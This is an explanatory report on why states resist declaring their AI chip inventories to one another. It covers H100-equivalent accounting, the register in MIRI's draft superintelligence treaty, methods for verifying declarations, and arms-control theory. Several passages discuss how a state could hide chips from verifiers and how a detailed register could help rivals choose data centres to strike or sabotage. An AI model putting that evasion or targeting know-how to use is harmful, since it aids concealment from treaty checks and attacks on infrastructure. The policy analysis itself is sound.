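# Declaring national AI compute to other states: why governments resist, and why treaties are harder to pass than national rules

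## What a compute inventory declaration is

A compute inventory declaration is a report in which a state tells other states, or an international body, how many AI chips are on its territory, what types they are, and where they are located. An AI chip is a processor designed or mainly used for training and running AI models, and "compute" is the computing capacity that a set of these chips provides. The declaration resembles the lists of weapons that states exchange under arms control treaties. Researchers have drafted registers for this purpose, and several governments already collect part of the data at home.

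No international agreement requires such a declaration, and the diplomacy of late 2026 has not moved towards one. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the United States and China agreed in September on a dialogue and an incident channel. These concern the risks and benefits of AI, not how many chips anyone holds. In November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the signatories will work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, but VOA mentions no duty to report chips. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should keep control of military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military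 AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor even that agreement.

### Chips, data centres and a common unit

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) like those Nvidia sells, or custom designs such as Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a San Francisco research group that compiles public data on AI. Operators mount the chips in servers and house the servers in data centres, which supply power and cooling. A cluster is a set of chips wired together closely enough to work on one job, such as training a single large model.

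Counting data centres is a poor way to measure compute. The United States has 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but many data centres hold few AI chips or none. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-storey blocks. But in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found from satellite images that the north zone has so few cooling towers that it is unlikely to hold any powerful AI chips.

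A useful declaration has to give the type of chip as well as the number, because chips differ so much in speed. Chip counts are usually converted into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, does this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. By this measure, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, Nvidia's B200 as about 2.5 and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76. A state with 100,000 Ascend 910Cs therefore has about 76,000 H100-equivalents, while a state with 100,000 B200s has about 250,000.

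The unit is based on specifications on paper, and Epoch AI describes it as an imperfect proxy for real performance. Memory and the links between chips also matter, especially for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Two states could therefore declare equal totals but have quite different capacity for a given kind of work.

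### Why governments treat compute as strategic

*Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists who advise the United Nations, gives five reasons for basing oversight of advanced AI on compute. Compute is necessary for training frontier models, and the amount developers use has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. It is detectable because large clusters occupy buildings and draw power. It is excludable because a government can withhold chips from someone, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. It is also quantifiable, and its supply is concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

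The rest of the chain is also concentrated. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. An American declaration would therefore probably consist mostly of a few firms' inventories.

Chinese institutions also stress the importance of computing power. CAICT's *Analysis Report on Computing Power Center Service Providers in Southeast Asia* (2026), from a research academy linked to the Chinese government, calls it "a strategic high ground in global industrial competition". The properties that make chips easy to count also make them worth denying to a rival, and the United States has restricted their sale to China on those grounds.

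### Declaring, verifying, limiting and controlling exports

Public debate often runs four separate policies together.

Declaring chips means reporting what chips a state has. A declaration alone doesn't prove that the report is accurate or limit how many chips the state may have. A state with ten million chips complies fully by reporting ten million.

*Verifying* means checking the statement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. It divides verification techniques into unilateral ones, such as satellite imagery and espionage, which need no help from the state being examined, and cooperative ones, which need that state to participate actively by demonstrating its own compliance.

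The Horinger study shows roughly how much outsiders can learn on their own. Cottier and Bye used the type, size and number of visible cooling units to estimate how much heat four buildings can shed, and from that estimated their combined electrical capacity at 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation, to estimate which chips fill the racks. They estimated that the three buildings already running held 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That would be precise enough to expose a declaration of 10,000 or 300,000. But if China declared 50,000 and had 100,000, both numbers would fall well inside the interval, so the estimate could not reveal the discrepancy.

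*Limiting* means agreeing to cap the number of chips or to restrict what their owners may do with them. Capping the number requires some kind of count, but states can count chips without committing to a cap. A count is also easier to check than restrictions on use. The UN's advisers list the amount of compute and its location among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not today verify rules about the computations inside data centres, though they think five years of serious effort would make it possible.

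*Export control* is a national rule about sales abroad, which a government can adopt without the agreement of other states. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a rule that the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026. Sellers need a licence under the rule to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. They also need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Shipments to those countries are exempt if the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports them monthly.

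Under an export control, the seller's government can have a good idea of where chips go while the host government knows almost nothing. On 1 December, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reported. A government without this information could not make an accurate declaration even if it wanted to.

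### Who receives the data

The significance of a chip inventory depends on who receives it. When a company reports to its own state's regulator, the regulator can compel an answer, and domestic law governs how it may use the information. Companies file monthly reports of this kind under the new American export rule.

A rival state that receives the table can use it for its own military and industrial planning, and no court will stop it. The state that supplied the data can do little in response except stop supplying it. An international body can keep the details confidential and give its members only a summary, but then every member has to trust the body's staff and computer security.

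Some proposals do not distinguish between reporting to a developer's own government and reporting to an international body. In their brief, the UN's advisers describe a system that they say computer scientists are discussing. A developer would notify "their host government or a designated international body" before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would confirm that the notice exists before renting out the compute. The notice would cover training runs, not chips. The brief presents the two recipients as alternatives and leaves politics outside its scope, but for a government, most of the politics concerns who receives the report. Only a report to another state or an international body counts as a compute inventory declaration here.

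### How AI compute is divided in 2026

No official figure exists for the world's AI compute, so the figures below are outsiders' estimates. Stanford HAI gives a total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts it at around 20 million in May. The total is rising fast, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months.

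The most recent estimate by country dates from October. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and data on domestic production, and finds that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips that China makes itself), and some 18% everywhere else. An older Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. The older estimate comes from a list of known clusters and the newer one from trade and production data, so the difference between them doesn't show that China's share fell. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the list's Chinese entries as lower bounds, because its coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

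Estimates of China's absolute total vary more than the percentages suggest. The newsletter ChinaTalk published two in 2026. One added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and Western cloud access, and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, worked backwards from the workloads that Chinese companies run and reached 2.8 million. Its author admits to a good deal of guessing, so the close match between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated China's total at 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. A newer ChinaTalk model, from November, puts rented foreign compute at about a fifth of China's supply and at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If those two figures describe the same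 pool, the total is near 6 million. Some of the spread between these estimates reflects growth during the year, but much of it probably comes from differences in method.

Smuggling accounts for part of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute China had. Official trade statistics do not resolve the uncertainty because they conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

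A declaration also raises the question of whose compute to count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that "AI supercomputer location does not necessarily determine who uses the computational resources," since customers can rent many of these systems remotely. Chinese companies do this on a large scale. The Institute for Progress expected about 24% of China's compute to come from data centres abroad by the end of 2026, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). It also warned that this use is hard to measure, because cloud providers rarely disclose their customers or how much each one uses.

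A declaration by territory would list those chips under Malaysia or Indonesia, although Chinese companies train models on them. A declaration by owner would divide the chips differently again. The five American companies' 71% is not the same compute as the 72% located in the United States, because some of those companies' chips are abroad. Epoch AI also notes that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use.

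### What supporters want, and why critics object

Supporters want declarations mainly for what they would make possible. The UN's advisers argue that verified information about AI capacities would give governments a common source of facts, lower the risk of an arms race, and help to detect and deter breaches of any later agreement. Harack and colleagues add that states can accept deals they would otherwise refuse once they can check on each other, as happened with missiles towards the end of the Cold War. Critics who think declarations unwise worry first about security. The UN's advisers themselves acknowledge that basic information such as location or computing capacity could leak other strategic secrets, and that governments may resent the checks as interference in domestic matters. Those who think declarations premature can point to the state of the technology. At one extreme, experts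 estimate that building verification into the hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars; at the other, they think it is impossible. Meanwhile, a developer can rent capacity in a country outside the scheme. A chip count may also reveal little about what a rival can do. The Institute for Progress estimates, according to ServerNews, that the United States has about 16 times China's compute for training AI, yet the best Chinese models trail the American ones by only about six and a half months. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that several people in Washington told her the United States should widen its lead before it slows its own AI development, but none could say how large a lead would be enough. She was asking about the pace of development, not inventories, but a government that thinks this way has little reason to exchange chip counts with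 China soon.

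## What states would have to hand over

The most detailed draft of a compute declaration is Article V of a treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until researchers know how to do it safely. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and think such AI would plausibly lead to human extinction. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a computation. That is about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Inspectors could not enforce the ban without knowing where the chips are, so Article V would require each state to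 find its AI chips, gather them in declared facilities and list them.

### The register in Article V

The duty to declare covers any set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s, if the chips sit in one place, are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job. This threshold is low, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building would fall just outside the rule, and adding a third would bring all 24 chips under it.

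The authors chose 16 partly because of training time. On their somewhat optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level above which a training run would need approval, and two years to reach the banned level. Very few individuals own that many chips, so the rule would mostly spare hobbyists. The authors describe their numbers as guesses that need more study, and other researchers would draw the line far higher. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and they think a threshold of hundreds of thousands may be practical. (Theirs is a working paper published by RAND, an American research organisation, before formal peer review.)

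Each state would have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to send its register to the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections and keep the records. The register would list each covered cluster's location, the type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where these exist, and the interconnects that link the chips. The state would then have to send an updated register at least every 90 days.

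Between updates, a state has to announce any planned chip transfer at least 14 days ahead, even one between two of its own cities, and the technical body has to approve it. Inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, the state can move chips first and report as soon as possible. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction, because otherwise a state could write off chips on paper and keep using them.

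Rivals would still get the register if a state sent it to an international body. Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, without filtering or withholding anything. Both would therefore receive the full register of a state such as Malaysia or France.

The treaty would also require much more than an inventory. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, a state would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. Baker and colleagues likewise distinguish declaring who owns chips, which is all a compute inventory covers, from declaring what the owners do with them. They regard the second kind of declaration as far more sensitive because it would contain the models and algorithms themselves.

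### The conversion formula and a worked register

To add up different chips, the draft rates each type by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second, leaving out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. Each operation is a multiplication and an addition, which explains the factor of 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. An H100 does 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing another chip's TPP by 15,824 gives its value in H100-equivalents.

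(The figure 15,824 also turns up in the draft with a different meaning. Sixteen H100s together perform 15,824 trillion operations per second, because one performs 989 trillion. The cluster threshold expressed in TPP is 16 times higher, at 253,184.)

Suppose an invented country, Arvenia, has bought chips from both American and Chinese suppliers. At 0.76 of an H100, Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,026. Arvenia's first register might look like this, with the last column added for the conversion:

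| Location | Chip type | Quantity | Identifiers | Interconnect | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port city, cloud company | H100 | 40,000 | 40,000 serial numbers | 400 Gbit/s between servers | 40,000 |
| Inland valley, telecoms company | Ascend 910C | 25,000 | 25,000 serial numbers | 400 Gbit/s between servers | 19,000 |
| Capital, university laboratory | H100 | 16 | 16 serial numbers | 100 Gbit/s between servers | 16 |
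| Capital, university laboratory | Ascend 910C | 8 | 8 serial numbers | 100 Gbit/s between servers | 6 |
| **Total** | | **65,024** | | | **59,022** |

The state would not have to list the university's 16 H100s if the laboratory had no other chips. But with eight Ascends in the same room, the laboratory has about 22 H100-equivalents, and the state would have to list all 24 chips. Chips in one place count together, so spending a few thousand dollars to network them would make no difference.

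Suppose the telecoms company then sells 5,000 Ascends to a buyer in another member state. Arvenia gives 14 days' notice, and the two governments agree with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt. Arvenia's next register shows 20,000 Ascends in the valley and a national total of 55,222 H100-equivalents. The buyer's state adds the 5,000 serial numbers to its own register. If another 200 chips burn out, they stay on Arvenia's list until someone certifies that they no longer exist.

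### Why 99% is not complete enough

A census that found 99% of a population would be a very good census. Under a limit on training, a chip register with the same coverage could still be useless. Take a state that declares its chips as one million H100-equivalents and leaves out 1%, or 10,000. Each can perform 989 × 10¹² operations per second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Thirty days have 2,592,000 seconds. The hidden chips could therefore perform

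10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

in a month, which is ten times the draft's limit and about two and a half times the compute behind DeepSeek-R1. They would pass the limit itself in about three days. Scher and colleagues, who assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, arrive at 1.2 days.

A state would need to hide only about 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.1% of a stock of one million, to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. The absolute number of missing chips matters more than the percentage, as Scher and colleagues point out, so the largest owners would have to account for the highest percentage of their chips. On current estimates, 1% of the American stock is around 140,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach the limit in five hours.

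Outside estimates are far less accurate than this. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger has a margin of uncertainty about ten times the 10,000 chips in the example.

As algorithms improve, states would have to declare smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10,000 hidden chips could do next year what 30,000 can do now, and the cluster threshold would have to drop from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and fewer than two after the second. At some point the register would have to include consumers' computers. Scher and colleagues give this as a main reason their treaty also restricts AI research.

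How complete a register must be depends on its purpose, though. A state that only wants to know whether its rival has two million chips or four million would learn nearly everything it needs from a list with 1% missing. Near-perfect coverage is necessary because of the training limit, and an agreement to exchange chip counts without such a limit could tolerate much larger errors.

### Listing chips or listing data centres

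A simpler declaration would list whole data centres, perhaps with the operator and the electrical capacity of each. Arvenia's would have three lines. Foreign governments could check the larger sites by satellite, and nobody would have to collect serial numbers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, so several modest data centres can increasingly do the work of a large one. Chips are closer than buildings to the activity that governments want to regulate, and they come from a narrow supply chain. Scher and Thiergart would monitor data centres too, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

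An address also gives little idea of how much compute a site has, as Huawei's north zone at Horinger shows. If Arvenia replaced the 40,000 H100s in its port city with 40,000 Nvidia B200s, its list of addresses would stay the same while its compute rose by about 60,000 H100-equivalents.

Serial numbers make other checks possible. An inspector who finds the same number at two sites knows someone has moved chips to pass an inspection. A number that appears in the manufacturer's records but in no state's register belongs to a missing chip. Baker and colleagues think a register of individual chips is not strictly necessary, but agree that it makes verification easier.

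Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to establish where the chips are. Inspectors could visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This could start immediately if states let the inspectors in. Alternatively, servers around the world could send signals to each chip and time its replies, since the delay limits how far away the chip can be. This method needs no visits and may disclose no more than the chip's general area. But it would require new chips or an extra processor beside the old ones, and anyone who extracted the secret key a chip uses to sign its replies could fake its location.

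Classified government sites are a problem for both kinds of list. Article V of the MIRI draft makes no exception for them. Another article allows lighter checks at sensitive facilities, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors, but the address would still be in the register. The draft acknowledges that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, even of computers that have nothing to do with AI, and that special treatment could make the agreement look unfair. A government that left a secret data centre out of the register would risk being accused of cheating. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret programmes will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, so a rival that compared sales with the register might notice the gap.

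### Cross-checking a declaration

No single source of evidence would confirm a register, and the available ones work best on large clusters. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each would be to foreign checkers, by the size of the cluster in H100-equivalents:

| Evidence | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supply records | very | very | very | very | very |
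| Inspections | very | very | very | very | somewhat |
| Satellite and aerial images | very | very | somewhat | no | no |
| Electricity use | very | very | no | no | no |

These are the authors' judgements, not trial results, but the physical reasoning behind them is simple. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, along with a substation and transmission lines that a satellite can photograph. The authors would also send inspectors to other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. But the 10,000 chips missing from the earlier example need only 7 megawatts. In one building they are barely large enough a load to detect in satellite images, and a state that split them among ten buildings would leave very little to see.

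Harack and colleagues classify images as a unilateral technique, and inspections and most access to company records as cooperative. The unilateral checks are weakest against small, scattered clusters, where a careful government would hide its chips.

Sales records can cover clusters of every size. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of them from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, then comparing the totals with the registers. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of the records. But the records list only the official buyer, so the paperwork for chips smuggled into China names someone else. Huawei also holds its own sales records, and it is based in China, the state whose declaration those records are supposed to test.

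Baker and colleagues treat sales records, images and inspections as supplements to stronger checks, because a determined state could get around all three, for instance by building a data centre underwater. Even that might be discovered, since few companies know how to build one and their employees could talk. One of the stronger checks they propose is following a random sample of chips from the factory to destruction and confirming each one's location and owner along the way.

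Inspectors may need to check only a small sample of chips. If a state has diverted one chip in a hundred, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip. If it has diverted one in a thousand, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000. They have to draw the sample from the factory's production list, because a state could leave diverted chips off its own register. The method is also weaker for the millions of chips already sold, because inspectors would have to reconstruct where those chips are and who owns them.

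Many of those production lists would come from TSMC in Taiwan, which China would hardly accept as an ordinary member state. Taiwan is also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but allows international inspections of its nuclear facilities, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement.

Baker and colleagues would also measure power inside declared sites, by attaching sensors to the chips and comparing the readings with the work the operator claims to have done. This can expose undeclared use of declared chips, but it cannot find chips missing from the register. It is also imprecise, because if the sensors on a million declared chips missed 1% of the total activity, the operator could hide as much computing as 10,000 secret chips could do. To find secret clusters, Baker and colleagues would also rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. States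 could set these up fairly quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small group of loyal employees.

The MIRI draft allows challenge inspections when evidence points to a hidden site, with access within 24 hours and a limit of 20 such inspections per country per year. But each inspection needs the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. As drafted, either country could veto an inspection on its own territory, even though their declarations matter most.

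### The authors' own view of the politics

Scher and colleagues think their treaty would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they say the political will to adopt it does not exist. They write that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, and hope that a finished text will be useful when that happens.

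They also acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry, and risk leaking sensitive information through the checks themselves. As a last resort, it would permit cyberattacks or military strikes against a state trying to build superintelligence. A government could reject those terms and still consider exchanging only chip counts. But the authors doubt that voluntary declarations would reassure anyone, because each side would assume that the other was hiding chips.

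## Why a list of chip locations is a security risk

A register detailed enough to reassure a rival would also show that rival what to attack. States have faced the same problem with weapons, and the main theory of it is Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). An arms race costs both sides a lot of money, which they could save by negotiating the same outcome, yet such agreements are rare. The common explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can prove it is not cheating by allowing inspections, so they try to explain why states refuse them.

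A rival that inspects a site may learn more than it needs to know. For example, an inspector who confirms that a military base has no banned missiles may also see how to attack the base. Written reports carry a similar risk, because readers can infer things the state never meant to reveal.

### When a deal is possible

Any agreement has to meet two requirements. The other side must learn enough to be fairly sure of catching a cheat, but not so much that it gains a large military advantage. In simple form, a deal is possible only if some level of disclosure *d* satisfies both

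P(d) ≥ P_min and C(d) < V

where P(d) is the chance that the other side would detect cheating, P_min is the lowest chance it will accept, C(d) is what the disclosure costs the declaring state in security, and V is what the deal is worth to that state. (Coe and Vaynman put the second condition differently. In their model, disclosure goes too far when the other side would gain more by exploiting the information, through an attack or an arms build-up, than by keeping the deal.)

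The more a state would gain by cheating, the higher P_min has to be. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, Coe and Vaynman's condition for honesty is

[λ + P × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret build-up succeeds in a given period, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. S is what the cheating state loses when the deal collapses, which happens if the build-up succeeds or the other side detects it first.

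Take Arvenia, the invented country from the sample register, and suppose that λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 35 and k is 1. The right-hand side comes to 6 and the left-hand side to 2 + 8P, so the rival needs at least a 50% chance of detection. Suppose also that the deal is worth 10 to Arvenia, and that it has these options (all the numbers are invented):

| What Arvenia discloses | Chance that its rival would detect cheating | Security cost to Arvenia |
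|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 0 |
| National total | 25% | 1 |
| Addresses of large sites | 40% | 3 |
| Full register | 60% | 13 |
| Full register, with inspections | 90% | 20 |

The full register would satisfy the rival, but it would harm the declaring government more than the deal would benefit it. Every less harmful option falls short of 50%, so no deal is possible, although both governments would like one.

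Small changes in the numbers can reverse this. If the rival already knew most of what the register contains, Arvenia might lose only 6 by handing it over, and the deal would work. If the gain from a secret AI project were 30 instead of 35, a 37.5% chance of detection would be enough, and Arvenia could disclose only the addresses of its large sites. But if the agreement only exchanged information and limited nothing, it might be worth just 2 to Arvenia, which would then disclose only its national total.

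Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off between transparency and security contributed to the Iraq War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government that kept a data centre off a register might likewise be hiding something other than a forbidden AI project.

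Coe and Vaynman show that negotiators worried about this trade-off in very different periods, but it is harder to show that the trade-off made the talks fail. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks reject deals largely because the other side won't accept monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy them. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) gives domestic politics a separate role, arguing that the uncertainty around a change of leader or social unrest can help rivals agree.

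### How AI chips score

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts 24 armament technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the economy use them (integration). When a technology is hard to distinguish and widely used, a rival has to inspect it closely to detect a violation, and close inspection exposes too much other information. The paper calls this combination the "dead zone". It includes cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites, and attempts to limit the technologies in it have nearly all failed. The one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

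The two difficulties combined in the late 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Inspections might have shown what each craft was for, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that they could reveal too much about American space systems.

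AI chips are not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, although they say most of what they excluded would count as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. AI chips certainly would by their criteria. The same H100, in the same rack, can run a customer-service chatbot or help pick bombing targets, and its owner can switch between the two by loading different software. Civilian use is very wide and military use is growing. Only the price of the chips counts against wide adoption, and companies that cannot afford to buy them can rent.

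Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to fail. They suggest that states regulate what others do with such technologies rather than whether they have them, and admit that this means responding only after the damage is done.

Their forecast concerns limits on military AI, but an inventory would require less checking. If a state has to list every AI chip whatever its use, verifiers don't need to tell military chips from civilian ones. They still have to find the hardware, which is hard, but they don't have to inspect the software. In this respect, AI chips are more like warships, aircraft and tanks, which are easy to recognise but widely used. States have reached agreements on many such technologies by relying on their own intelligence or by limiting inspectors to certain places. Those states still had to protect their secrets, and a state that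 declared its chips would have to as well.

### Attack and sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from seizing a dominant lead in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that might achieve it. States would use cyberattacks or, if necessary, strike data centres. A government asked to fill in the register would notice that the MIRI draft, which would collect the addresses, also permits military strikes as a last resort.

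Data centres have already been attacked in war. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires did more damage. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that the damaged facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. Some customers will never recover their data, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

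It is less certain that Iran picked the sites deliberately. The Wall Street Journal describes the drones as aimed at American data centres, but Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026), written within days of the attack, reported that it was unclear whether Iran had meant to hit AWS. The sites were also ordinary cloud facilities. AI data centres tend to be much larger, which makes them easier targets, and they cost $50 billion or more per gigawatt, according to The Wall Street Journal. Emirati officials have since raised the idea of building data centres underground or placing drone defences beside them.

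Whoever chose the targets did so without a register. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that data centres of this kind are massive and hard to hide. This evidence suggests that declaring the address of a big site would give an attacker little help.

A full register would help a rival choose which data centres to attack. Chapple said that Amazon has generally set up its services so that losing one data centre matters little, because others nearby take over the work. Losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity. Amazon doesn't usually disclose how many data centres it operates, so an outsider can't be sure which ones back each other up. A rival that knew the location, chip count and interconnects of every cluster could better judge which combination of sites, and how few, it needed to hit.

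Saboteurs could also use the list in peacetime. Vaynman and Volpe warn that inspections of civilian factories can reveal new opportunities for sabotage. A list of the chip types and network links at each site would help saboteurs decide which equipment to tamper with before delivery or which software flaws to study.

Negotiators have kept target information out of agreements before. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed close monitoring of the country's reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman think this omission made the deal possible, because access to the bases could have given the United States valuable targeting information.

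### Spies and secret computing

Coe and Vaynman think disclosure is most dangerous where a state keeps other secrets in the same place as the thing it declares. Data centres often hold such secrets. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* points out that companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run most of them and also work with the military. If a register listed 5,000 new chips beside an intelligence headquarters, a foreign service could guess who was using them and whose employees were worth recruiting, even if the entry named no customer.

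Leaving secret sites out of the register may not protect them, because a rival can compare the register with satellite images. If the images show 50 buildings with the cooling equipment of a large data centre and the register lists 47 of them, the rival has only three left to investigate.

Regular updates would add to the problem. A rival could use the MIRI draft's 90-day registers and advance notices of transfers to follow a build-up as it happened, for example at a naval laboratory. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq, which is a reason to doubt that an international body could keep such data secret.

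The risk varies by country. Coe and Vaynman contrast a state with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites, with one where the government controls the press and the military runs those sites. The first has less to lose from inspections because outsiders already know so much about it. The United States is much closer to the first type, although its cloud companies also do military work. China's government controls the press and conceals more, so an equal exchange of registers would probably reveal more about China than about the United States.

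### Showing weakness or strength

Even a single national total can be a military secret. In 1932 Britain's Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some stocks of war material had, in its words, "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Britain could accept the shortage only as long as other countries didn't know about it. It had also promised to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared the French would stop believing the promise once they saw how little Britain had. Coe and Vaynman cite this fear as a main reason the disarmament talks between the wars never produced limits on armies or air forces.

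A government short of AI chips could also have reason to hide its total. Its allies may count on its AI-assisted defences, and its rivals may hesitate because they overestimate those defences. Declaring a low total could also confirm to Washington that its export controls are working. Declaring a high total is risky too, since a rival that learns it is behind may buy more chips or look for ways to disable the declared ones.

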